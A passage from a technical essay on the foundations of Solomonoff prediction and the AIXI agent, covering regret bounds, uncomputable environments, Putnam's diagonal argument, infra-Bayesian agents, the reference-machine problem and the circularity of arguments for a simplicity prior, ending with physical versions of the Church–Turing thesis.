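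This protection holds only if the expert is limited to computable strategies. Hu and Shmaya prove that an ignorant expert who has the answers to the halting problem can pass any computable test of this type that rarely rejects the truth. We therefore need some assumption about the source, or about what the forecaster can compute, before we can treat a good forecasting record as evidence that the forecaster knows the source.

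## What is lost if the environment is not computable

A well-known defence of Solomonoff's theory also starts from an assumption about what forecasters can compute. Observation cannot settle whether nature is computable, but on this defence the theory doesn't need nature to be computable. People and machines can only follow computable methods of prediction, and Solomonoff's predictor does nearly as well as each of those methods on any data. The programs in the universal prior then represent ways of forecasting rather than possible worlds.

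This defence uses a distinction that *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) draws between two meanings of "universal". A predictor is universally reliable if it does well whatever process generates the data. It is universally optimal if it does not do much worse than any other possible method, whatever the data are. Reliability requires an assumption about nature, since no method does well on everything, whereas optimality seems to require only an assumption about methods. Sterkenburg compares the move from reliability to optimality to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does.

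### A bound that holds on every sequence

The defence rests on the regret bound that follows from dominance. A mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a member with weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a computable predictor in the universal prior M, this bound is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the predictor. If a forecasting method takes 1,000 bits to write down, M loses at most about 1,000 bits more than that method over any period. Over a million observations, the excess averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per observation.

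The regret bound involves no average over possible data and no true measure, so it holds even if an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the worst bit. The theorem that M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, however, requires the true measure to be in the mixture. The regret bound is weaker in one respect, because it limits only the total regret. As Sterkenburg points out, this does not guarantee that the mixture's forecasts approach certainty on every sequence where some rival's do.

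*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) uses the bound to compare M with sources outside the mixture. If a computable predictor loses only a little more than a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then M also loses only a little more, plus the same constant. This holds whether or not the true probabilities are computable. How much an uncomputable environment worsens M's predictions therefore depends on how well computable methods can predict that environment, which varies greatly.

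### Three uncomputable sources

Consider first a coin whose chance of heads, θ, is an uncomputable number close to 0.3. Laplace's rule, which dates from the eighteenth century, forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. Multiplying these forecasts together gives a sequence with h heads and n − h tails the probability

h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!

The true source gives the same sequence the probability θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h). The regret of Laplace's rule is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

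log₂ [ (n + 1) · (n choose h) · θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) ]

Everything after the factor n + 1 is the probability that n flips produce exactly h heads, which is at most 1. The regret is therefore at most log₂(n + 1), or about 20 bits in a million flips. Even someone who knows θ exactly loses about 881,000 bits on those flips, because the outcomes are random. Laplace's rule is a very short program, so M does nearly as well as the rule. M's expected regret never exceeds a fixed number of bits if θ is computable, while the bound grows with the logarithm of n if θ is uncomputable, but this difference is too small to notice in practice.

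The halting sequence, which records for each program in turn whether it stops, is uncomputable in a more obvious way. Yet every finite part of it has a very short description. For the first 2²⁰ programs, about a million, it is enough to know how many of them stop:

1. Run all 2²⁰ programs in parallel and count those that have stopped.
2. Wait until the count reaches the given number.
3. Print 1 for each program that has stopped and 0 for each of the others, which will now never stop.

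The number takes 21 bits, and specifying that there are 2²⁰ programs takes about ten more. The complexity of the first n bits is therefore on the order of log n, a result known as Barzdin's lemma. M assigns a string at least the weight of any program that prints it, so its total loss on the first million bits is at most about 30 bits plus the length of the routine. If the routine takes 500 bits, an inequality in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* implies that the average probability M assigns to the wrong bit is below 0.04%.

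M can forecast a sequence that no program can print because M is not computable either. Its value for a string depends on which programs would eventually print that string, however long they take, which is the kind of information the halting sequence contains. A real forecaster has to answer after a finite wait, and no computable formula gives a wait that is always long enough, so the calculation above gives no guarantee for a computable approximation of M.

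On the third source, M does no better than guessing. Chaitin's number Ω, named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is the probability that a program chosen by coin flips eventually stops:

Ω = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p that stop

Here the programming language must be one where no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the sum is at most 1. Anyone who knew the first n binary digits of Ω could work out which programs of up to n bits stop. They would run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p stopped, until the total reached the number given by those n digits. Any program of at most n bits still running at that point could never stop, because it would push the total above Ω.

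The digits therefore have no description much shorter than themselves. If a program much shorter than n bits could print the first n of them, a slightly longer program could find every string that programs of up to n bits print, and then print a different one. This is a contradiction, because the longer program would itself be shorter than n bits. A computable predictor that saved many bits on these digits could be used to compress them into such a description. All computable predictors therefore lose about one bit per digit, as does M, whereas someone who was told the digits would lose nothing.

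Whether a source is computable is a poor guide to how well M can predict it. Ω and the halting sequence are both uncomputable and contain the same information, but Ω packs into about 20 bits what the halting sequence spreads over a million. As a result, M can predict the halting sequence almost perfectly, but it can predict Ω no better than the flips of a fair coin. The coin is a computable source, yet every predictor's expected loss on it is at least one bit per flip.

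A source may also be partly predictable. If a device prints each bit of Ω twice, the rule "repeat the previous bit at every second step" predicts half the output without error. The rule is computable, so M's total loss is at most about half a bit for each bit printed.

### What a relative guarantee leaves out

The regret bound compares M only with other methods. It holds on the digits of Ω because M and all the computable methods fail there. If the important features of an environment were like these digits, M would be optimal in the sense of the defence but still useless. So the defence still needs the factual premise that some computable method can succeed in our environment. This premise is weaker than computability, and past success in prediction is at least relevant to it.

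The bound also limits only the total loss. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* stresses that such bounds do not guarantee the next forecast, and gives an example. After n ones in a row, M's probability for a 0 is about 2^(−K(n)), which is larger when n has a short description. If M were used to predict sunrises, it would give a missed sunrise a higher probability after 2²⁰ days than after a typical number of days of similar size. These probabilities have a finite sum, but a single bad forecast at the wrong time could do serious harm.

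### Putnam's argument and the attempt to escape it

A more basic objection is that nobody can use M. Putnam published the argument behind it in 1963, against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

In Sterkenburg's simplified version, we take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it. At each step, we compute the predictor's forecast and choose a bit that it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor has a loss of at least one bit at every step, while a program that prints the sequence could predict it without loss.

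Laplace's rule, for example, begins with a forecast of 1/2, so we may choose 0. It then gives 1 a probability of only 1/3, so we choose 1. The counts are now equal, and the forecast returns to 1/2. If we choose 0 at every tie, the result is 010101…. Laplace's rule loses about 22 bits on the first twenty bits of this string, while treating them as fair coin flips would lose only 20. A person would see the pattern at once, but if the person's own method is computable, it fails on another sequence built in the same way.

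Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes how much a computable method can still achieve if it sometimes fails to answer. Karlis Podnieks published the method in 1975. After n bits, it considers only the first log₂ n programs on a list and searches for one that has printed all the data so far. It then predicts that program's next bit. Each wrong prediction rules out the program behind it, so the method makes at most about 20 errors in the first million bits. Its error rate falls to zero on every computable sequence.

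However, the method may search forever without finding a program. If program number 20 prints the data, the method is guaranteed to keep answering only after about a million bits. If no program prints the data, it may stop answering altogether. Belot also proves that no computable method that always answers can keep its long-run error rate below one half on every computable sequence. He finds a similar limitation in computable Bayesian learners. They can match any other computable learner, but in general those that do cannot become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they receive.

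Solomonoff's theory seems to avoid Putnam's argument, which relies on the fact that no computable measure dominates all computable measures. The larger class of semicomputable rules contains M, which dominates every rule in the class. We might then count the semicomputable rules as the possible methods, which would make M a possible method that is as good as any other.

Sterkenburg argues that this does not work, because a forecast is a ratio, M(xb)/M(x). A program can approach the top and the bottom of the ratio from below, but as the estimate of the top rises, the ratio goes up, and as the estimate of the bottom rises, it goes down. The program therefore never knows on which side of the true forecast it is. To prove that M's forecasts are not semicomputable, Sterkenburg supposes that they are and uses another diagonal argument:

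1. Extend the sequence with 1s until the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2. This must happen, because M learns to predict an unending run of 1s. If the forecasts were semicomputable, a program could recognise when it had happened.
2. Add a 0, to which M gives a probability below 1/2.
3. Return to step 1.

The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would keep making bad forecasts for ever, which contradicts its convergence on every computable sequence. So a program can only produce estimates that eventually converge to M's forecasts, without showing how close they are. A forecaster has to stop at some point and use the current estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the method is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, no person or machine can follow the method. We could allow forecasters a device that solves the halting problem,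 but then their rivals could use one too, and Putnam's argument would apply again at that higher level.

Any approximation of M that we can run gives up universality, which was the reason for admiring M. This weakens a possible defence of M, that it is an ideal for real methods to approximate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

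This conclusion seems right for methods that someone could use. The regret bound is still a theorem about M, but it no longer shows that anyone can do as well as every computable rival. A more limited version of the defence still holds. Given a thousand computable forecasting methods, we can mix them with equal weights and compute the result. On any sequence from any source, the mixture never does worse than the best of them by more than log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This guarantee is practical because someone has chosen the thousand methods, and that choice is an ordinary inductive assumption.

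### Why agents get less protection than predictors

Dominance still limits AIXI's losses in predicting the percepts that follow from its own actions, but it does not limit how much reward AIXI misses by never trying something else. A weather forecaster learns whether it rained regardless of the forecast, so the same data can score every rival method. AIXI is more like a doctor who gives a patient one drug and does not learn what another would have done.

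Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, show that this problem is serious even when the environment is deterministic and computable. They measure an agent's value by its discounted future reward, an average that gives less weight to the distant future. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero, so it can keep making occasional mistakes forever.

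For any computable discounting scheme, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. The proof uses two environments. In the first, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". The second is identical except that, after some late time, a long enough run of "down" makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it receives the same percepts in both environments and cannot tell them apart. In the second, it keeps receiving 1/2 when it could have a value of at least 3/4. Better prediction would not help, because the agent already predicts the results of the actions it takes perfectly.

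Putnam's argument has a counterpart for agents. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 when the action differs from the one the policy would choose and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows that policy gets no reward, although the best policy gets 1 at every step. Weakly optimal agents must therefore be incomputable. Lattimore and Hutter construct one for geometric discounting, in which the weight of future rewards falls by a constant factor per step. Its bursts of exploration become longer but less frequent. For some other discounting schemes, no weakly optimal agent exists at all.

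AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, contrary to Hutter's conjecture. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it eventually stops exploring. Asymptotic optimality is a lenient standard, as Lattimore and Hutter admit. An agent that walks into a trap with no exit counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there.

The defence of Solomonoff's predictor therefore doesn't apply to AIXI. That defence relies on a guarantee that holds whether or not the environment is computable. AIXI lacks the corresponding guarantee even in computable environments, so there is little assurance that it will perform well if the environment is not computable.

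### Guarantees without an exact model

Some researchers have tried to obtain guarantees for agents whose hypotheses do not include an exact description of the environment. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, uses hypotheses that describe the environment only in part. Each specifies a set of probability distributions and leaves open which applies.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it are much harder to model. A partial hypothesis can specify the first and set only limits on the second. Formally, a hypothesis assigns to each action a a set C(a) of distributions over outcomes. At each step, nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend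 on everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret over T steps is

T · maxₐ min_{μ ∈ C(a)} E_μ[r] − the agent's expected total reward

taken for the least favourable environment that stays within the sets. The first term is what the agent could guarantee itself if it knew the hypothesis was true but expected the worst in every other respect.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another gives the same reward with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The second action guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. This holds even if the probabilities change at every step according to an uncomputable rule, provided they stay within the ranges. An agent that relies on such guarantees therefore does not need to assume that the environment is computable.

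Some hypothesis in the agent's class must still be true, but it need not describe the environment completely. A less specific hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees less. A hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true and guarantees only the lowest possible reward. Appel and Kosoy prove that for certain classes of hypotheses an agent's regret grows only as the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors, so its average shortfall per step shrinks to zero. They do not claim that their algorithm is fast enough to use. They do not measure regret against the best action in hindsight, because earlier work had found environments of this type in which that regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

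Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In their main learning experiment, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In "risky" worlds, the option with the higher probability of reward sometimes gives a loss of 1,000. A Bayesian agent starts by assigning a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and chooses the option with the best worst-case value.

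When 99% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent believed this, it performed identically to the infra-Bayesian agent, with a median regret of 9.6. When the Bayesian agent instead gave risky worlds a prior probability of 1%, its median regret rose to about 610. For a predictor, a prior weight of 1% on the true hypothesis adds at most 6.6 bits to log loss. The agent lost far more because it could discover the trap only by choosing the option that contained it. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's unnecessary caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

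These results concern small problems in which the agent's actions do not change the situation it faces next. Aryal and colleagues report that regret still grows in proportion to time. Because both agents had the true environment among their hypotheses, the experiment shows what happens when a prior gives the truth too little weight. It does not yet test the case the theory was designed for, in which no hypothesis describes the environment exactly.

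## What data can show about a simplicity prior: proofs and the charge of circularity

In the experiment with risky worlds, a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses included the true environment still did badly, because its prior gave that environment a probability of only 1%. Both the weights in a prior and the list of hypotheses therefore matter. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI give shorter programs more weight. Whether data can support this preference for simplicity depends on what its defenders mean by it.

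### Three claims about simplicity

People who defend a simplicity prior may be making a claim about the world, that simple hypotheses are true more often than complicated ones, or a claim about methods, that learners who prefer simple hypotheses predict better than learners who do not. The second claim can be true even where the first is false. Suppose the relation between two quantities is slightly curved, and we have five noisy measurements. A fourth-degree polynomial can pass through all five points, but it fits the noise as well as the curve. A straight line will often predict the next measurement better, although the true relation is not straight.

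Another claim, that short codes are a way of writing down a prior, is purely mathematical. If four hypotheses have the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, the rule 2^(−length) gives them the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Conversely, one can turn any prior into codes by giving each hypothesis a code whose length is about −log₂ of its probability. Someone who thinks the strangest of the four hypotheses is the most likely can therefore give it the code 0 and call it the simplest. As Sterkenburg points out, simplicity is relative to a code just as high probability is relative to a probability distribution.

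The mathematical claim is a theorem, so no observation can count for or against it. But the theorem implies that the other two claims have no definite content until someone specifies a code. In Solomonoff's theory, the reference machine provides the code.

### The invariance theorem

The standard reply is that the choice of machine hardly matters. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can run any program, there is an interpreter, a program for U that reads programs written for V and carries them out. If the interpreter is c bits long, every program for V becomes a program for U that is c bits longer. The same argument works in the other direction, so if c is the length of the longer interpreter,

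|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. The interpreter also links the universal priors of the two machines. Each program that contributes to M_V(x) has a counterpart that contributes at least 2^(−c) times as much to M_U(x), and vice versa. Therefore

2^(−c) ≤ M_U(x) / M_V(x) ≤ 2^c

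The ratio in the middle is the Bayes factor between the two priors. No data sequence, however long, can favour either prior by a factor of more than 2^c.

The constant depends on the two machines and not on the data, so it matters whether we choose the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and then collect more data, the difference in their loss per bit shrinks to zero. But if we start with a particular data set, there is no limit on how much two machines can disagree about it. For any string, however irregular, we can build a machine that prints it from a one-bit program. Real data sets are finite, and the theorem does not determine which machines are acceptable for them.

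A bounded ratio also doesn't mean that the forecasts eventually agree. In a chapter published after *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg notes that any two universal priors disagree forever on some sequences, although the 2016 paper had inferred eventual agreement. For example, suppose that one prior gives the next bit a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.4, and that they swap these values at every step. The ratio alternately doubles and halves, so it stays within fixed bounds although the forecasts never get closer. If the source is computable, however, such a sequence has probability zero.

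### What a million bits can show

Suppose the interpreters between U and V are at most 500 bits long, and the best program for U compresses a million bits of data to 300,000. A universal prior gives a string at least the weight of its shortest program, so the losses are as follows.

| Prior | Total log loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Structureless prior (every string of a given length equally likely) | 1,000,000 |
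| Universal prior on U | at most 300,000 |
| Universal prior on V | at most 300,500 |

The Bayes factor against the structureless prior is at least 2^700,000 if we use U and at least 2^699,500 if we use V. The choice of machine changes the exponent in this bound by less than 0.1%, so the defenders are right that it hardly matters in this comparison.

In the comparison between U and V themselves, however, a lead of 500 bits would be a Bayes factor of about 3 × 10^150, far more than anyone needs to change their mind. The invariance theorem therefore allows strong evidence for one universal prior over another, but it limits the total, no matter how much data there are. With a data set of only 400 bits, the theorem guarantees nothing of interest, because one prior could predict every bit almost perfectly while the other did no better than guessing.

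The regret bound also limits how far a computable rival can outperform a universal prior. A method with a 10,000-bit program can do so by at most about 10,000 bits, even if someone designed it for exactly that data. No such bound holds for the structureless prior. On the string 010101…, it loses one bit at every step, while a universal prior's total loss stays below a fixed number. On coin flips, the structureless prior does better, but only by a constant.

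The universal prior can therefore win this test by any amount but lose it by only a little. A large win shows that the data contain a pattern that some program can exploit. If all strings were equally likely, no predictor could beat guessing on average, which is the idea behind the "no free lunch" theorems. But a large win does not show that simple hypotheses should have been given more weight. For example, we can take a universal prior and multiply by 2^(−100) the weight of every hypothesis with a program of up to 20 bits. The new prior is strongly biased against the simplest hypotheses. Because it still gives each of them some weight, it never loses to the original by more than 100 bits, and it beats the structureless prior on our million bits by almost as much as the original does.

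### Machines that make AIXI behave badly

A predictor may tolerate a few hundred bits of extra loss, but a difference of a few bits between priors can determine everything AIXI does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct two universal priors that show this effect on AIXI.

The "indifference prior" applies to an agent that has two actions, 0 and 1, and whose rewards count only in the first m steps. It is built by altering the reference machine so that every program starts with m extra bits, one for each step. Where the bit is 1, the program receives the opposite of the agent's action. For m = 3 there are eight possible strings of extra bits, all with the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the program is equally likely to receive any of the eight possible action sequences. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's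 behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow any computable policy π that the designer chooses, for example "always do nothing". Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves just as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever. The new prior is

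ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small number. Leike and Hutter scale the value of a future so that 1 is the best possible and 0 the worst. With ε = 0.01, the agent starts out thinking ν a hundred times as likely as ξ. While it follows π, the two give the same probability to everything it observes, so the odds remain at a hundred to one. A departure from π has an expected value of at most 1/101, even if ξ promises the best possible future. AIXI therefore follows π for as long as it expects a value of more than 0.01 from doing so.

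As a predictor, ξ′ is nearly as good as ξ. It gives every history at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss is at most 7.6 bits higher. But an agent that uses ξ′ may never do anything. In a task where each correctly predicted bit earns a reward of 1, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

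The agent's own experience never corrects the mistake, because the two hypotheses differ only about actions the agent does not take. An outside observer who saw another agent depart from π and receive any reward would know that ν is false. So whether data can test a prior depends partly on who chooses the actions that produce the data.

Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, an agent's expected reward averaged over all environments with universal weights, also depends on that choice. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the weights come from another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

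One exception is an agent that looks only one step ahead, which predicts sequences well because threats about the distant future do not affect it. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in certain environments where no mistake is permanent, if they look further and further ahead. Additional exploration can remove the dependence on the machine in the long run, but it requires the agent to take actions it has good reason to think are dangerous or very damaging.

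### The search for a natural machine

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a principled way to exclude such machines as unnatural. He considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, which is higher when the interpreter is shorter, and looked for a distribution over machines that these simulations would leave unchanged. Such a distribution would have determined each machine's weight without anyone having to choose, but he proved that none exists.

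A more modest proposal is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some familiar machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the familiar machine. Their own figures also suggest that a limit on interpreter length would allow one of the worst priors. With ε = 0.01, it takes only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mainly on how complicated the policy π is, and "always do nothing" is very simple.

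Solomonoff long regarded the theory's dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. By 2009, as Sterkenburg recounts, he had come to see the choice as a necessary way of putting prior information into the theory. This seems to be the most defensible position, but it gives up the idea that the theory supplies a starting point independent of prior opinion.

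### Neth's dilemma

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, uses a simple case to show why the choice of machine matters. After ten 0s in a row, most people expect another 0. On an ordinary machine, the program for endless 0s is shorter than the program for ten 0s followed by 1s. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the opposite is true. The name comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which an emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has yet observed it and it is blue. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to opposite predictions about the next one. Preferring the simpler description does not help unless we already know which language to measure simplicity in.

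Defenders reply to this objection that all universal priors converge on the same predictions with probability one. To the charge that the universal prior is incomputable, they reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that these replies do not work together, because computable approximations need not converge with one another.

Two computable priors are not guaranteed to converge as data accumulate. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior p does no better than guessing on some computable sequence D, so p gives the whole of D probability zero. Another computable prior p′ may give D a positive probability. The theorem that guarantees convergence then does not apply, because p′ allows for a possibility that p excludes. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that, in such cases, p′ must give positive probability to "polarisation", in which the same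 growing body of data drives p and p′ towards maximal disagreement.

If we accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are possible, all of them will exclude some computable sequence from the start, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. A defender could also say that the universal prior expresses our real opinions and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since it can only represent and act on a computable one. His reply depends on what it means for an agent to have a prior, which he leaves open.

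The dilemma is a strong objection to the claim that the theory is both objective and usable, but it is helpful for testing. On the sequence D, p loses at least one bit at every step, while the total loss of p′ stays finite, so the Bayes factor in favour of p′ grows without limit. Data can therefore separate two computable priors as decisively as one likes, although they can never do this for two universal priors.

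### Whether the reliability proof supports simplicity

Some writers have claimed that a proof can support the preference for simplicity without any data. Sterkenburg finds the argument in many works on the subject, including the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, and reconstructs it as follows:

1. Solomonoff's predictors prefer simple continuations of the data.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
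3. Therefore, predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

"Reliable" means that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, and "in essentially every case" means whenever a program can at least approach those probabilities from below.

His objection uses a representation theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013. There are two ways to construct a predictor of Solomonoff's kind. One can feed random bits to a universal machine, which gives short programs more weight. Or one can list all the semicomputable rules and mix them with any positive, suitably computable weights. The second construction makes no use of length or simplicity. The theorem is that the two constructions produce exactly the same class of predictors. For example, the prior that penalises the simplest hypotheses by a factor of 2^(−100) is also the universal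 prior of some machine. Those hypotheses have long programs on that machine, so they count as complicated.

We can therefore replace "prefer simple continuations" in the argument with "assume that the source is semicomputable". The conclusion is then that predictors which assume a semicomputable source are reliable if the source is semicomputable. In Sterkenburg's words, "We got out what we put in." Any Bayesian mixture over a list of hypotheses is likewise reliable if the true hypothesis is on the list. For example, a predictor that considers only coins with a 1/3 or a 2/3 chance of heads will learn the right chance if the coin is one of those two, but nobody would take this as support for a preference for simplicity.

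Sterkenburg's later chapter adds that even the first construction does not need the link with program length. One can replace the random bits with almost any other computable source of input and still obtain the same class of predictors, although short programs then no longer get more weight in any clear sense. The predictors are reliable because of dominance, which requires only that no hypothesis has a weight of zero.

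This defeats the argument as a proof about the long run, but the weights can still matter. By the regret bound, if the truth has a 20-bit program on our machine, we lose at most about 20 bits more than someone who knew the truth from the start. With the extra penalty, that limit rises to about 120 bits. The preference for simplicity therefore determines which worlds we learn quickly. Whether it is a good preference depends on whether the worlds we meet have short programs, a factual question that the reliability theorem does not address.

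Rathmanner and Hutter defend Solomonoff's universal prior on different grounds, arguing that it combines two old and reasonable principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham preferred the simplest. The universal prior keeps every consistent hypothesis but gives simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter also compare the prior in an inductive inference to the axioms in a deductive proof. They give the universal prior the role among priors that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, has among systems of axioms.

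If the prior is comparable to an axiom, demanding a proof of it is unfair, because nobody proves axioms. But the preference for simplicity is then a norm rather than a claim about the world, so it cannot explain why people who follow it predict successfully. The appeal to Epicurus and Ockham also does not determine which universal machine to use, because every universal prior keeps all the hypotheses and favours the ones that are short in its own language.

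Solomonoff also defended his method by arguing that it can serve as a "gold standard" for practical ones. Sterkenburg replies that every computable prediction method approximates some universal prior, because we can choose a universal machine that runs only that method within the time allowed. Since every such method meets the standard, the standard gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses.

### The argument from past success

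Most people who prefer simple theories would probably appeal to experience instead, arguing that simple theories have worked well in the past, so we should expect them to work well in the future. Li and Vitányi, quoted by Sterkenburg, write that the link between compression and good prediction is "vindicated in practice". The obvious worry is that this argument is circular.

Suppose that in 100 past comparisons between a simple theory and a complicated one, the simple theory predicted better 80 times. Consider three hypotheses about this record:

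- **No advantage:** the simple theory wins half the time.
- **Lasting advantage:** the simple theory wins 80% of the time.
- **Expiring advantage:** the simple theory wins 80% of the time until tonight and 20% of the time from tomorrow.

The Bayes factor between a lasting advantage and no advantage is

(0.8/0.5)^80 × (0.2/0.5)^20 ≈ 235 million

so the record is excellent evidence that simplicity has been more than a matter of taste. But the Bayes factor between a lasting advantage and an expiring one is exactly 1, because both give every past result the same probability. If we think a lasting advantage more likely, our prior made it so. The natural reason to give is that an expiring advantage is a more complicated hypothesis, and this is the preference that the argument was supposed to justify. On a gruesome machine the expiring advantage is the simpler one, and the same record would support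 the opposite advice.

The argument is therefore circular if it is meant to convince someone who has no preference for simplicity, or who has a gruesome one. This is the general problem of induction, which affects every argument from past observations to future ones, including the argument that bread will continue to nourish us. But someone who already expects lasting patterns can use the record without circularity to find out whether simplicity is one of them. They could also have found that it was not, for example if the simple theory had won only 50 times.

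Even for such a person, an informal list of successful theories is poor evidence. Scientists prefer simple theories, so they test more of them. If they test 90 simple theories and 10 complicated ones, and half of each kind succeed, 45 of the 50 successes will be simple even though simplicity made no difference. A fair record must include the failures. A successful theory may also look simple partly because scientists later developed notation that let them write it briefly. To avoid this, one has to fix the measure of simplicity before looking at the results.

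### Comparing priors once the machine is fixed

Once we fix a machine or another definite code, the claims about the world and about methods become ordinary hypotheses. Each computable prior gives the data a definite probability. We use each prior to forecast the data bit by bit and add up its log loss. If one prior's total is ten bits lower than another's, the Bayes factor in its favour is about a thousand.

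Someone who chooses the code after seeing the data can build the data into it and get a loss of almost zero. One remedy is to publish the code beforehand. Another is to add the length of its interpreter, written in a language everyone accepted in advance, to the total loss. If a new code saves 3,000 bits on the data but its interpreter takes 5,000, the data don't support it, unless its author published it before anyone collected the data, in which case all 3,000 bits count.

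A single long sequence still provides little evidence about the weights, because two priors that cover the same hypotheses can differ by at most a fixed number of bits. Using many separate data sets and restarting each prior on every one gets around this limit, because the differences add up.

There are 2,097,151 programs of up to 20 bits, and with a time limit we can run them all. A flat prior gives each program the same weight, so its total loss is 21 bits by the time the data have singled out one program. A simplicity prior divides the weight equally among the 21 possible lengths, from 0 to 20, and then equally among the programs of each length. Its loss for a program of ℓ bits is ℓ + log₂ 21, or about ℓ + 4.4 bits. This is 8.6 bits lower than the flat prior's loss if the data come from an 8-bit program, but 3.4 bits higher if they come from a 20-bit program.

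Suppose we have 100 data sets, each from a program of one of these two lengths. If 40 come from 8-bit programs, the simplicity prior scores about 141 bits better in total. If only 10 do, the flat prior scores about 219 bits better. The simplicity prior scores better if more than about 28% of the data sets come from 8-bit programs. Under the flat prior, a program of exactly 8 bits should turn up only about once in 8,000 data sets. The claim that simple hypotheses are true more often is here a claim about frequencies, which enough data sets can support or refute to any degree.

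The result would hold only for the chosen code and the kinds of data in the collection. A grue-like code could reverse it, and so could a collection picked for its regularity. But anyone who accepts the code and the sampling method has to accept the result, whatever they thought about simplicity before.

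## Evidence from physics on whether nature is computable

The comparisons between computable priors assumed that a program produced each data set. The computability premise is that programs can describe the sources of real data. A data stream alone cannot settle whether this is true, but physicists also have theories about how the sources work, which they have tested in many other situations. If a well-supported theory gave some observation an uncomputable probability, that would be evidence against the premise.

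### Versions of the physical thesis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that the original Church–Turing thesis of 1936 is about which calculations a person could carry out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper, not about physics. Claims about physical systems became prominent in 1985, when the physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical system.

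Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish a modest, a bold and a super-bold version of the physical thesis:

- Modest: a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes.
- Bold: a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, whether or not it is a computer, to any required accuracy.
- Super-bold: a Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, including questions about its whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable.

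The super-bold version implies the bold one, which implies the modest one.

AIXI's premise is closest to the bold version. The modest version is too narrow because it covers only computing systems, and most of an agent's environment, such as the weather, is not one. The super-bold version is stronger than necessary, since an agent only has to predict its upcoming percepts, not answer questions about an infinite future.

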